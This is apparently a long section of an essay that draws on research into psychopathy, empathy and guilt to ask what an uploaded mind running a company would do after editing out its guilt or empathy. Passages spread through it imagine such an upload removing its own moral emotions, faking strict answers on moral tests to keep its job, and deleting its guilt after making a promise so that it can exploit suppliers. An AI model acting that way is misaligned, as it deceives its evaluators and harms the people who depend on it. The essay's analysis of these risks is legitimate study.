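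Another possible defect of the usual empathy questionnaires is that they measure only the range from warmth to indifference, although some people enjoy seeing others suffer. Vachon's *Development and validation of the affective and cognitive measure of empathy (ACME)* therefore introduced a new questionnaire, and its later version has a scale for scorn, sadism and pleasure in other people's pain. Scores on that scale correlated moderately to strongly with aggression. If cruelty predicts aggression better than indifference does, this is mildly good news, because the edits would make an upload indifferent but not cruel. But they wouldn't remove any cruelty it already had. On Byrnes's account of social drives, people can enjoy an enemy's suffering, and an upload could still do so after every edit.

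### Callous people outside prison

Most studies that use Hare's checklist recruit people in prisons or secure hospitals, but most people with strong psychopathic traits are probably elsewhere. Gillespie and colleagues cite Hare's estimates that 1 per cent of the general population and 25 per cent of prisoners have psychopathy. In a country that imprisons one person in 150, which is roughly the American rate, psychopathic prisoners would be one in 600 of the population, or about a sixth of everyone with psychopathy. The other five-sixths would be free at any given time. The estimates are rough, and some of those free people would have been in prison before. Still, a sample of prisoners leaves out almost everyone who is callous but careful, and an edited upload would resemble those people most.

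Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, pooled 92 samples of people rated for psychopathic tendencies. People with more of these tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. They were also moderately less likely to lead by inspiring their staff and taking an interest in them. The researchers concluded that concern about psychopathic leaders may be "overblown".

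Men with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly more effective as leaders, while women with stronger tendencies were less effective. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms interpret this as a double standard, in which people tolerate or even reward ruthlessness in men and punish it in women. They also report that a moderate level of psychopathic tendencies may suit a leader best. They suggest that boldness helps a leader make hard decisions in uncertain times, while too much recklessness and nastiness frightens the staff.

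These studies don't measure how much harm such leaders do. Landay and Harms say that the less effective leaders were worse at "fostering productivity", but a manager can be very productive by cheating suppliers who can't afford to sue. The ratings also combine traits that the edits would separate, such as impulsivity and a lack of guilt. If psychopathic leaders perform badly because they are impulsive, an upload that deleted its guilt would not share that weakness. It might score very well on every measure in these studies and still do a great deal of damage.

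The limited evidence about harm mostly concerns employees, who intensely dislike working for people with little empathy or remorse. Landay told Medical Xpress (2018) that aggressive or threatening leaders cause more stress and make more workers leave. Staff tend to find another job instead of reporting the abuse, so much of the harm may go unrecorded. Losing staff also hurts the leader, but it would hurt an upload less if it had replaced its managers with copies of itself.

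### Larsen's criticism of the diagnosis

People who score high on the checklist may not have less empathy than others, though all of this assumes that they do. *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* (The Common Reader, 2026) quotes the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen as saying that virtually every claim about psychopathy has failed when researchers tested it. In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), Larsen argues that courts should stop using the diagnosis.

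Larsen and three colleagues examined the claim about empathy in a review of 66 studies with 5,711 participants, all of whom had taken some form of Hare's checklist. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, a summary of the review, reports that only 182 of the studies' 1,672 results, about 11 per cent, were statistically significant. Assessors had given many of the participants points for lacking empathy, yet these participants mostly did about as well as anyone else on tests of empathy. Larsen and colleagues take this to mean that assessors can't reliably tell who lacks empathy.

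Counting significant results is a crude way to look for an effect, because small studies often miss real ones. If psychopathy lowered empathy by 0.40 of a standard deviation, a study with 20 people in each group would miss the difference about three times out of four. But if this explained the non-significant results in the review, they should be less common in studies with high statistical power, and they were more common there, at about 89 per cent of results compared with 81 per cent in studies with low power. Larsen and colleagues suspect that some of the significant results were false positives.

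The review doesn't pool the results because over a third of the studies had not reported the necessary statistics, and about half the data in a pooled analysis would have been missing or estimated. It also includes many tests of whether people can recognise emotions in faces and voices. These measure cognitive empathy, so a normal score doesn't show that the person shares the feelings they recognise.

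*No feelings for me, no feelings for you* (Burghart and Mier, 2022) pooled results from 72 articles on adults who had filled in the Interpersonal Reactivity Index or a questionnaire about their awareness of their own emotions. Across all measures of psychopathy, the correlation with empathic concern was −0.29, which supports the usual view that more psychopathic people feel less concern for others. But the correlation depended heavily on who was judging the psychopathy. It was −0.62 on one questionnaire in which people rate their own meanness, and −0.02 when an assessor scored Factor 1 of Hare's checklist.

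The figure of −0.62 is probably too strong, because people who describe themselves as mean on one form will naturally describe themselves as unconcerned on another. The figure of −0.02 comes from only six samples, and its confidence interval is wide (−0.29 to 0.26). Lilienfeld and colleagues add that questionnaires often agree poorly about the emotional side of psychopathy even when their total scores agree well, so a person who scores as callous on one may not on another.

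Another possibility is that people with psychopathy can feel empathy but seldom do. Burghart and Mier describe an experiment in which 22 men and women on parole looked at pictures of people in pain. When the researchers asked them to feel more concern, brain areas associated with affective empathy became more active, including in those with high checklist scores. Burghart and Mier suggest that people with psychopathy may attend only to what serves their current goal. If so, an upload that had deleted its empathy would differ from them, because it couldn't feel empathy even when asked to.

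Larsen and his critics disagree less than they seem to about how dangerous psychopathic people are. He objects to describing them as extraordinarily dangerous and says that checklist scores are at best moderately correlated with later offending. Gillespie and colleagues, writing partly in reply to him, found a moderate correlation. The disagreement about empathy matters more for uploads. If high scorers have ordinary empathy, their crimes can't be due to a lack of it, and we can learn very little from studying them about what the empathy edit would do.

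### What the weak correlations leave open

The correlations are evidence against the idea that affective empathy is all that keeps most people from violence. They don't show that removing it from somebody would make no difference, partly because the questionnaires are poor measures. Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, found that people's ratings of their own cognitive empathy explain only about 1 per cent of the variation in their scores on tests of it. People may know more about what they feel than about how well they read others, but callous people have reasons to hide their callousness.

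If the errors in two measures are unrelated, the correlation that researchers observe is

r(observed) = r(true) × v₁ × v₂,

where v₁ and v₂ are the correlations of each measure with the thing it is supposed to measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that v₁ is 0.5 for an empathy questionnaire and v₂ is 0.7 for a record of someone's aggression. An observed correlation of −0.11 would then imply a true one of about −0.31, nearly three times as strong. Errors can also inflate a correlation when they are related, as when the same person fills in both forms. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation with dangerousness of 0.34 when people rated their own psychopathy and 0.21 when clinicians did, although the two sets of studies differed in other ways too.

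Almost everyone in these studies has some empathy, which is another problem that better questionnaires would not solve. Among people who eat reasonably well, vitamin C intake barely predicts health, but anyone who stops getting it altogether will develop scurvy. Moral emotions might work in the same way. A little guilt might be enough to keep most people honest, so that having more would hardly matter but having none would matter a great deal. Studies of high scorers on Hare's checklist could have tested this, since those people are supposed to have almost none of these emotions, but if Larsen is right, we can't assume that.

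It is also unclear whether psychopathic traits cause antisocial behaviour or result from it. Gillespie and colleagues cite research following young people over time, which found that changes in antisocial behaviour were more likely to lead to changes in psychopathic traits than the reverse. People who keep hurting others may become callous because being callous makes their lives easier. An upload that closed plants every week might harden in the same way without editing out its empathy or guilt. Gillespie and colleagues also cite studies in which children with psychopathic tendencies went on to do more frequent and serious harm than other children whose behaviour had been equally bad, which suggests that callousness itself adds to the harm.

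Experiments would settle this better than correlations, but existing experiments try to make people less callous, not more. Gillespie and colleagues describe one study in which family therapy improved the behaviour of callous teenagers even though they remained about as callous as before. In another, 23 families with callous young children took part in a programme that coached parents to be warmer. The children became less callous and less aggressive, but there was no comparison group. The first study suggests that callous people can learn to behave better while staying callous. That gives the reason view some support, but the study doesn't show whether the teenagers acted from principle or because behaving well benefited them.

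Even a weak effect could matter for an agent that makes thousands of decisions. In the earlier example, the unedited upload made 1,000 decisions a day, and five of them did harm. Suppose an edit raised the upload's willingness to do harm by as much as Factor 1 of the checklist seems to raise the risk of violence in people (d = 0.11). That would multiply the odds of harm by about 1.2, bringing the total to about six harms a day. If the edit had the effect of psychopathy as a whole, which Gillespie and colleagues put at an odds ratio of almost 3, the total would be about 14 a day.

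Both figures are only a rough guide to scale, because they are estimates of the effect of changing a single mind based on a difference between groups of people. They also leave out the time the upload would save by no longer feeling guilty. If that doubled its pace, the totals would be about 12 and 29.

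## Whether people with psychopathy understand right and wrong

Callous people may hurt others because they don't know it is wrong, or because they know and don't care. The difference matters a lot for uploads because, on the reason view, understanding that an act would wrong somebody can restrain an agent that feels no guilt. If removing an upload's guilt also removed that understanding, the upload would lose this restraint too.

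Sentimentalists and rationalists both cite psychopathy as evidence for their views. Sentimentalists say that people with psychopathy reason well and can recite the rules, but feel nothing for their victims and go on hurting them. If that is accurate, reason alone isn't enough to restrain people. Rationalists reply that people with psychopathy also reason badly. If so, they are much weaker evidence that reason isn't enough, because their poor reasoning could explain why they hurt people.

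### Hitting and talking in class

Researchers usually test whether someone can tell moral rules from conventional ones, such as rules of etiquette, by asking whether an act would still be wrong if somebody in charge allowed it. Nichols adapted this test for his experiment on table manners. Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, gives a typical pair of examples, a pupil who speaks in class without raising a hand and a pupil who hits a classmate. Most people say that the teacher could permit the talking but not the hitting. They also think the hitting is worse, expect it to be wrong in other places too, and explain that it is wrong because it hurts somebody. Children can tell the two kinds of rule apart from about age three.

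In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the test to ten men with psychopathy, all inmates of a psychiatric institution, and ten men without it. Six of the ten with psychopathy failed to draw the usual distinction. They said that talking, like hitting, would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Blair had expected them to say that a teacher could permit both. The men with psychopathy also mentioned the victim's pain less often than the other men did when they explained their answers.

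Blair thought these men had a defect in what he called the violence inhibition mechanism. Researchers had noticed that a dog will often stop attacking an opponent that bares its throat. Blair suggested that people have a similar reflex. Signs of distress, such as a sad face or crying, trigger it, and it makes an attacker pause and feel bad. A child who hits a playmate and sees tears gets this feeling, and after enough repetitions the mere thought of hitting produces it. Nobody cries when a pupil talks out of turn, so the thought of doing that stays neutral. On this account, the learned feeling makes hitting seem wrong even when the teacher allows it. A child with a very weak reflex would learn to see both hitting and talking out of turn simply as things adults forbid.

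Blair and colleagues later tested part of this by showing pictures to 18 psychopathic men convicted of murder or manslaughter and measuring their skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. These men reacted less than other men to crying faces, but just as much to a coiled snake or a shark's mouth. This supports the idea that other people's distress affects them weakly, but it doesn't show that they understand morality less well.

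The mechanism makes the distress edit look riskier. Being upset by a crying face is closer to personal distress than to compassion, so the edit might remove the reaction that Blair thinks teaches children not to hit. But an upload would already have learned that lesson, and whether an adult can forget it is a separate question.

### Removing the incentive to look good

Blair's participants may have condemned talking in class so firmly because they were inmates of a psychiatric institution and hoped that sounding strict about rules would help them get out. To reduce this incentive, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs*, gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them that half were moral wrongs and half merely conventional ones, and asked them to sort the acts. Anybody who called every act a moral wrong to make a good impression would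 get half the answers wrong.

Prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they performed. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people can't know what is morally wrong.

*Psychopaths and blame*, a philosophical paper on whether psychopathic people are responsible for their actions, objects that telling people how many of the acts are moral wrongs makes the test easier. It also points out that prisoners did somewhat worse if they scored higher on the affective facet of Hare's checklist, which covers lack of remorse and empathy. This is weak evidence for the sentimentalists, since a result for one facet out of four could easily be due to chance.

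Blair's original result, which rested on the answers of six men, has not replicated well. Larsen (2020), in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired*, notes that Blair himself could not fully reproduce it in a second group of adults or in children. Later experiments by other researchers did not find the deficit. Many philosophers who wrote about psychopathy relied on the original result. By May 2019, Google Scholar listed 1,723 citations of the original study, but only 346 and 163 of Blair's two follow-ups.

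However, passing the test may not take much moral understanding. An anthropologist can learn which acts a village regards as grave sins and which as bad manners without sharing the village's morality. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an online study that tried to separate people's own moral judgments from their knowledge of society's. Some participants said whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy have different moral standards from other people and also a somewhat different idea of what society accepts.

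### What they say about dilemmas

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser used harder questions in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010). They gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. In a typical dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the participant could save them by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. In another version, he could save them by flipping a switch that sends the trolley towards one person instead. For each dilemma, the researchers asked the participant whether he would do it.

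All three groups were more willing to flip a switch than to push somebody, and their overall answers did not differ significantly. The psychopathic men did seem to have flatter emotions. In a separate test, a stressful task raised the stress hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not in them. Cima and colleagues inferred that people don't need normal emotions to make normal moral judgements.

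The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real difference. If psychopathy shifted people's answers by half a standard deviation, a comparison of 14 men with 35 would miss it about two times out of three. In four of the 11 dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, the psychopathic men were more willing to do it, by margins of 20 to 40 per cent. The experiment did not measure caring, so the "don't care" in the title is a guess, though a reasonable one given the men's crimes.

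*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some used dilemmas like the footbridge, and others used tests based on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who was more interested in people's reasons than their verdicts. One of these tests asks whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Whether participants answer yes or no, they score well if they appeal to principles such as the value of life or the need for laws, and badly if they appeal to what the man would gain or suffer.

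Overall, the correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement was 0.14, so the more psychopathic of two people chosen at random would give the more unusual answers about 54 or 55 per cent of the time. The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for the Kohlberg tests, though the latter was not statistically significant. These figures may be too high, because the average correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones.

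Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as the psychopathic response, but many philosophers defend that choice, so an unusual answer to a dilemma isn't necessarily mistaken. In a smaller analysis of which considerations people call morally relevant, people who scored higher on psychopathy gave less weight to whether somebody suffers harm (r = −0.26) and to fairness (r = −0.17). They seem to know that harm is bad but to find it somewhat less important than other people do.

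Only about one in ten of the participants in the main analysis came from prisons or psychiatric hospitals. The rest were students and members of the public, few of whom were likely to be extremely callous. The type of sample made no significant difference to the results, but the prison studies were small. *Rational, emotional, or both?* also found that the four facets of Hare's checklist had opposing effects on moral decisions, which could partly cancel out in a total score.

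People's moral judgments may also differ from what they would choose to do. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) studied 102 French students and reached the conclusion in their title, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. This fits the idea that callous people agree with everybody else about what is acceptable but act differently. However, Cima and colleagues had asked people what they would do and found no such difference, so the evidence for this idea is thin.

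### Knowing a rule and appreciating it

Most of these results count against the idea that people with psychopathy cannot tell right from wrong. Sackris quotes Larsen and two colleagues, who systematically reviewed 25 years of research and found people with psychopathy "equally capable compared with controls" of making moral judgements. But philosophers disagree about whether these findings refute the theory that moral judgement depends on emotion.

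Larsen thinks that researchers have tested the wrong prediction. If a person's feelings are weak but not absent, murder will still feel worse to him than theft, and theft worse than talking in class, so he can answer every yes-or-no question correctly. The theory predicts only that he will think each wrong less serious than other people do. Larsen suggests looking at where people draw the line between what is merely wrong and what the law should forbid. Most people would disapprove of a prankster who puts blue ink in a shampoo bottle, but wouldn't want him arrested. Someone with shallow emotions might think that many worse acts should be legal too, but nobody has directly tested this.

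If Larsen is right, psychopathy shows what happens when all of a person's emotions are weak. The guilt edit would instead remove one emotion completely and leave the upload's fear, ambition and affection unchanged. So even a perfect study of psychopathic judgement would leave some doubt about what an upload without guilt would think.

A test of automatic reactions found a larger difference. In *Are Psychopaths Responsible*, Sinnott-Armstrong, who also worked on the sorting test, describes giving prisoners a priming task. The idea is that a word like "murder" triggers a negative reaction in most people in less than a second, too quickly to control or fake. Prisoners low in psychopathy had this reaction, but in those high in psychopathy it was much weaker or missing, although they reacted normally to unpleasant words unrelated to morality. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that they can state moral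 rules but don't appreciate them, and that they use moral language as if in inverted commas.

That would describe well an upload that could explain exactly why it should not cheat a supplier but felt no resistance to doing it. But it is unclear how much of what he calls appreciation is understanding. A surgeon may stop reacting to the word "blood" without forgetting that bleeding is dangerous. If the automatic reaction is a habit of feeling, its absence shows that murder doesn't bother the prisoners the way it bothers other people. Sentimentalists and rationalists can both accept that.

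Blair's theory may also fit the evidence better when the questions are about distress. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the usual dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything. Participants high in psychopathy judged acts that would frighten somebody differently from other participants, but their judgements of physical harm differed very little. An upload with the same weakness would be more likely to misjudge sending its staff a threatening letter than running an unsafe factory.

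Sackris doubts that someone could be unable to tell right from wrong yet make other decisions normally. He argues that the brain has no separate faculty for moral judgement, because people decide what is wrong using the same general abilities they use for any other decision. Somebody whose moral judgement had failed should therefore have trouble with other decisions, including what to eat. Similarly, he says, people who lose nearly all emotion after a brain injury don't become ruthless. One such patient stopped speaking, and later said that nothing had mattered.

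By this argument, an upload that can still judge whether a supplier is likely to go bankrupt can probably also judge whether causing the bankruptcy would be unfair. But the argument doesn't rule out a narrower loss. Colour-blind people see with the same eyes and brain areas as everyone else and lack only one kind of signal. An upload could likewise keep its general powers of judgement but lose one of their usual inputs.

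### Nichols's argument from psychopathy

Nichols argued in 2002 that psychopathy threatens moral rationalism. His main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If moral judgement comes from reason, then people whose moral judgement is defective should also have some defect of reason that explains it.
2. People with psychopathy have defective moral judgement, as Blair's test seemed to show.
3. They have no such defect of reason. They are about as intelligent as other people, and they are good at working out what others think. Autistic children, who often find that difficult, pass Blair's test.
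4. They do respond weakly to other people's suffering, so the defect in their moral judgement probably comes from emotion.

Nichols made a separate argument against rationalists who say that nobody can really judge an act to be wrong without having some motivation to avoid it. He asked students about an imaginary criminal who kills people for their money and says he knows hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Most of them said the man really did understand that it was wrong. This shows that people find such a man conceivable, but it can't show that one exists.

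The main argument has lost its support, because later studies have not confirmed that people with psychopathy fail the moral/conventional test. This is also a problem for Nichols's own theory that a rule against harm seems more than conventional because breaking it upsets us. If people who are barely upset when the rule is broken still treat it as more than conventional, then either they have some other reason for doing so or a very faint feeling is enough.

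But sentimentalists don't need Blair's test. If people with psychopathy know that hurting others is wrong and do it anyway, they seem to confirm Hume's claim that knowledge alone doesn't motivate anyone. This simpler argument doesn't require their moral judgement to be defective, but it does require their reasoning to be sound, which Nichols's critics deny.

### Maibom and Kennett on psychopathic reasoning

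Maibom (2005) argues in *Moral unreason* that people with psychopathy have impaired practical reason, the reasoning people use to decide what to do. Intelligence tests tend not to detect this impairment. Once people with psychopathy are pursuing a goal, they notice little else, and they are slow to change course when an action that used to bring rewards starts to bring losses. In one card game, nearly every card wins money at first, and then more and more cards lose. Psychopathic prisoners have tended to keep playing long after it made sense to stop.

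Hare describes a man who wanted beer for a party but had left his wallet at home, and who attacked an attendant instead of going back for it. He showed no concern for the attendant, but he also unreasonably risked his own freedom to avoid a walk. Maibom concludes that rationalists can explain the immorality of such people just as well as sentimentalists can. A man who can't keep the risk to his own freedom in mind when he wants something is unlikely to consider a stranger's welfare or ask whether everyone could act as he does.

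Jeanette Kennett, who also argued that autistic people can be conscientious with little empathy, thinks people with psychopathy don't really treat anything as a reason, moral or otherwise. In her view, having a goal means letting it count tomorrow as well as today, and giving up tempting things that conflict with it. The patients in the classic case histories don't do this. They talk their way into a good job, then throw it away on a whim and hardly seem to mind. Kennett thinks that someone who isn't moved by what he will want next month can't be expected to care about what another person wants now. Like Nagel, she regards prudence and morality as two uses of the same ability.

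Both replies face the objection that many people are impulsive or bad at planning and still feel awful when they hurt somebody, so these defects in reasoning aren't enough to make a person callous. Rationalists could say that only a particular combination of defects causes callousness, but then they need to identify it and show that kinder people don't have it. The defects that researchers have measured are also fairly subtle, and hardly amount to an inability to have reasons.

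The case histories may also describe the wrong people, since the men in them are reckless as well as callous. Nichols needs an example of someone who is callous but careful, and who sticks to his long-term plans. If such a person knowingly ruined others whenever he could do so safely, he would be a real problem for the rationalists.

### An upload that plans well

None of the four edits would make an upload impulsive. It could still work towards a goal for years, notice when a plan had stopped working, and turn down a small gain today for a larger one later. If Maibom is right, the upload would lack one of the main defects that make people with psychopathy behave as they do, so those people are a poor model of the upload. Kennett's account supports the same conclusion, because an upload that plans for next year treats some things as reasons over time.

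This removes a reason to expect the worst from the edits, but it doesn't show that reasoning would restrain the upload. Even if people with psychopathy neglect others for the same reason that they neglect their own futures, someone who looks after their own future won't necessarily be considerate to others. A careful upload might see its suppliers' interests as reasons to act, as Kennett would hope, or it might see only its own interests that way and pursue them very efficiently. Good planning would also make any harm it attempted more likely to succeed.

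Asking the upload would not settle the question. After any of the edits, it would very probably still say that hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it, since most people with psychopathy seem able to say so. If it had to pass such a test to keep its job, it would have the same incentive as Blair's inmates to give strict answers, and it would know which answers were correct.

Maibom's account also suggests a risk for an upload that wants to remove its guilt. She attributes immoral conduct partly to attention that stays fixed on a goal and misses everything else. In ordinary people, guilt is one of the things that breaks this fixation. For example, an executive closing a plant might feel a pang of guilt and remember a promise to its workers. The upload wants to remove its guilt because such interruptions slow it down, but without them it might plan brilliantly and still fail to consider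 what it had promised.

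## How far guilt restrains people

Psychologists have studied guilt directly in prisoners, students and children. On the whole, guilt predicts good behaviour better than affective empathy does. Studies of psychopathy can't show what guilt does by itself, because lack of remorse is only one of the 20 items on Hare's checklist.

### Before the act and after it

If Ruth expects to feel guilty, she may decide not to lie about Daniel, and if she lies anyway, guilt may push her to put it right. In the formula for expected harm, expecting to feel guilty lowers the probability that someone attempts a harmful act, while feeling guilty afterward lowers the harm the act does in the end, if the guilt leads to repair. Emotion Researcher's *The Functions of Guilt* covers both cases, describing guilt as an emotion that protects relationships and that people feel when they do, or merely think about doing,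 something that threatens one.

Guilt differs from disappointment at a bad result because people can feel guilty even when they get what they wanted. The forum post *Guilt* gives the example of a man who kills his brother to inherit a throne and may feel guilty even if he becomes king as planned. If an upload lost its capacity for guilt but could still regret failed plans, that regret would therefore not replace guilt about successful ones.

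Some evidence suggests that guilt restrains people partly because they anticipate it. *Uncovering the Affective Core of Conscientiousness* (2012), which combined earlier studies, found that conscientious people are more prone to guilt than others but feel it less often, probably because they foresee the guilt and avoid the act. If so, the upload running the company could easily underestimate how much guilt restrains it, because it can count the hours its copies spend going over past closures but not the promises they never seriously considered breaking.

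Feeling guilty can also change how people behave. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) mentions an experiment in which Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au made people feel guilty during a repeated game where players could cooperate or exploit each other. Players who had been uncooperative then became more cooperative.

### Guilt and shame after jail

In *Two Faces of Shame* (2014), Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez studied 476 inmates of a county jail outside Washington, DC. Soon after the inmates arrived, the researchers assessed how prone each was to guilt, shame and blaming others. A year after the inmates were released, the researchers interviewed 332 of them and checked official arrest records for 446. The interviewers asked about crimes as well as arrests, according to Pacific Standard's *Can Shame Predict Whether a Released Felon Will Reoffend?*,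 so the study didn't depend entirely on whom the police had caught.

The more guilt-prone inmates were less likely to reoffend during that year. Shame-prone inmates tended to blame others for their troubles, and those who blamed others reoffended more. But among inmates equally inclined to blame others, the more shame-prone ones reoffended less. This link came mainly from their answers about wanting to hide. Perhaps people who want to hide also avoid the company that used to get them into trouble, though this is a guess.

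Some researchers think ashamed people get angry because they are trying to escape responsibility. *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt* argues instead that the anger is more primitive, and that people whose self-esteem has suffered simply get angry with whoever seems to have caused it. On either explanation, shame is an unreliable restraint, and it is the one the guilt edit would leave in place. It may still be better than nothing. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame* reports that Tangney and Stuewig themselves thought some shame in offenders was better than no self-critical emotion at all.

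Spruit and colleagues pooled 25 studies in *The relation between self-conscious emotions and delinquency* (2016). The correlation with delinquency was −0.278 for guilt and −0.130 for shame. If you choose two people at random, the less guilt-prone one is the more delinquent about 59 per cent of the time. For shame, the figure is about 54 per cent. The correlation for guilt is about as strong as the one Gillespie and colleagues found between psychopathy and dangerousness. This is striking because guilt is a single emotion and psychopathy is a whole syndrome, though the two reviews looked at different people and different kinds of bad behaviour.

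Guilt may not be the cause, though. Patient parents may make a teenager both more prone to guilt and less delinquent. Walters (2022), in *Conscience and delinquency*, pooled studies that measured young people's empathy, guilt or moral reasoning and then checked on them months or years later. These measures predicted delinquency, so the results don't depend on offenders becoming callous after they offend, but a good home could still explain both. The reason view also has some support. Heynen et al. (2023), in *Effectiveness of moral developmental interventions for youth engaged in delinquent behavior*, note that moral judgement and cognitive empathy are more strongly associated with reoffending than guilt, shame or affective empathy are.

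Bribery has more in common with running a company than most juvenile delinquency does. Neuroscience News describes two online experiments in which 2,082 college students played economic games and answered questions about their personalities. The guilt-prone students accepted fewer bribes, especially when taking the money would obviously hurt somebody. Guilt may therefore be less of a restraint on an upload whose decisions mostly hurt people it never sees.

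### What children expect a wrongdoer to feel

None of these studies separates expected guilt from felt guilt, but research on children comes closer. Psychologists tell a child a story, such as one where a child pushes another off a swing, and then ask how the pusher feels. Children of four or five know pushing is wrong, but they often say the pusher feels happy because he got what he wanted. Psychologists call this the happy-victimizer pattern. From about seven or eight, most children expect the pusher to feel bad.

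Malti and Krettenauer (2013), in *The Relation of Moral Emotion Attributions to Prosocial and Antisocial Behavior*, pooled 42 of these studies, with 8,009 participants aged 4 to 20. Participants who expected wrongdoers to feel worse tended to behave less antisocially (d = 0.39). With an effect of that size, if one well-behaved and one badly behaved participant were picked at random, the well-behaved one would expect wrongdoers to feel worse about 61 per cent of the time. The link with helpful behaviour was weaker (d = 0.26).

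The effect also depended on whose feelings the researchers asked about. For antisocial behaviour, it was 0.47 when children said how they themselves would feel after doing the wrong thing, and 0.26 when they said how a character in a story would feel. We would expect this if the thought of their own guilt holds people back, since knowing that others feel guilty is only knowledge about others. The effect was also larger in studies that asked how strong the feeling would be than in those that recorded only whether it would be good or bad.

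These results have weaknesses. The children's answers covered sadness and shame as well as guilt, and only about two of the 42 studies were experiments. Malti and Krettenauer also point out that what children expect to feel may reflect what they felt in the past. A boy who has pushed many children off swings and enjoyed it will expect to enjoy it again, so his behaviour may have shaped his expectations.

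If we ignore these problems and suppose the guilt edit raised an upload's willingness to do harm by 0.39 of a standard deviation, the odds of harm would roughly double. The upload that did five harms a day would do about ten, not counting any time it saved. The edit would remove guilt completely, though, and few if any of the children felt no guilt at all.

Like the happy victimizer, an upload after the guilt edit would know that an act was wrong but expect to feel no guilt about it. However, the four-year-olds who give happy-victimizer answers also share, help and comfort others without anyone telling them to, which makes Malti and Krettenauer doubt that young children lack moral motivation. These children have compassion, which the upload would also keep, but they don't have the power that the upload would have.

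### Who pays for the repair

When guilt does lead people to make amends, the loss sometimes falls on someone else. *What Is Moral About Guilt?* (de Hooge, Nelissen and colleagues, 2011) reports a series of experiments in which guilty people did more for the person they had wronged, but by taking from others around them rather than giving up something of their own. *Guilt hurts*, a summary of the research from the Center for Mind and Culture, compares this to the person's ethical window narrowing until it contains only the victim.

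Ruth might do the same. Suppose she makes it up to Daniel by giving him the next good project, which would have gone to Priya. Ruth feels better and Daniel has a project again, but Priya has lost one and doesn't know why. An upload that felt guilty about closing one plant could reopen it and close another.

*The exemplary social emotion guilt* (de Hooge, 2012) raises a different problem. In its experiments, wrongdoers felt less guilty, intended less to make amends and behaved less helpfully when someone else repaired the damage. So if the director happened to find Daniel a better project, Ruth's guilt might fade along with her compassion, even though her lie would remain uncorrected. Guilt and compassion may be harder to tell apart in practice than Ruth's story suggested. An upload might also learn to manage its guilt without any edit, by setting up a department of copies to compensate people.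 The copies that close plants might then do so more readily, knowing that other copies were dealing with the consequences.

These experiments weaken the case for felt guilt more than the case for expected guilt. If the repair comes at Priya's expense, felt guilt has only moved the harm from one person to another, whereas expected guilt could have prevented it by stopping Ruth from lying.

### Why a guilty conscience can pay

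In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argues that guilt can be an advantage to the person who feels it, even though it makes them pass up chances to gain by cheating. One of his examples is two people who could do well by opening a restaurant together, one cooking and the other handling the money. Each could cheat without the other finding out. If both expect to be cheated, they won't open the restaurant, but if each knows that the other would feel too guilty to cheat, they can go ahead.

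A small supplier dealing with the upload's company faces a similar problem. The supplier can buy a machine to make a part that only this company uses. The company has promised a fair price, but once the supplier has bought the machine, the company could insist on a much lower one, and the supplier can't afford to sue. Suppose that breaking the promise would make the upload feel guilty, and that the guilt would be as bad for it as losing an amount g. With invented payoffs, the game looks like this:

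| What happens | Supplier gets | Company gets without guilt | Company gets with guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier doesn't buy the machine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The supplier buys it and the company keeps its promise | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The supplier buys it and the company breaks its promise | −4 | 8 | 8 − g |

Without guilt, the upload would break its promise, because 8 is more than 5. The supplier can work this out, so it doesn't buy the machine, and both get nothing. With guilt, the upload keeps its promise if 5 is more than 8 − g, that is, if g is more than 3. If g is 4 and the supplier knows it, the supplier buys the machine and both get 5. The upload never feels guilty, and it earns more than it would without a conscience.

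Weaker guilt helps neither of them. If g is 2, breaking the promise is still worth 6, so the upload would break it and then feel bad. The guilt also has to grow with the temptation. If all the payoffs were a hundred times larger, g would have to be more than 300.

The supplier will rarely be sure what sort of company it is dealing with. If it thinks there is a probability q that the company's guilt is strong enough, buying the machine is worthwhile when

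5q − 4(1 − q) > 0,

so q has to be more than 4/9, or about 44 per cent. This gives companies without guilt a reason to pretend to have it, because one that succeeds gets 8. Frank therefore thinks that moral emotions evolved as signals that are hard to fake. They can't be impossible to fake. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, note that people do trust signs of guilt to some degree, but that guilt, unlike some emotions, has no standard facial expression or posture.

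Frank's argument also relies on people being unable to get rid of their guilt when it becomes inconvenient. An upload could make its promise sincerely, then delete its guilt after the supplier had bought the machine and take the 8. Suppliers who knew this might refuse to deal even with an upload that didn't intend to edit itself, unless they could inspect it. This is an inference from an argument about humans, but it suggests that just being able to delete guilt would make guilt less valuable to the upload.

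### When guilt-prone agents survive

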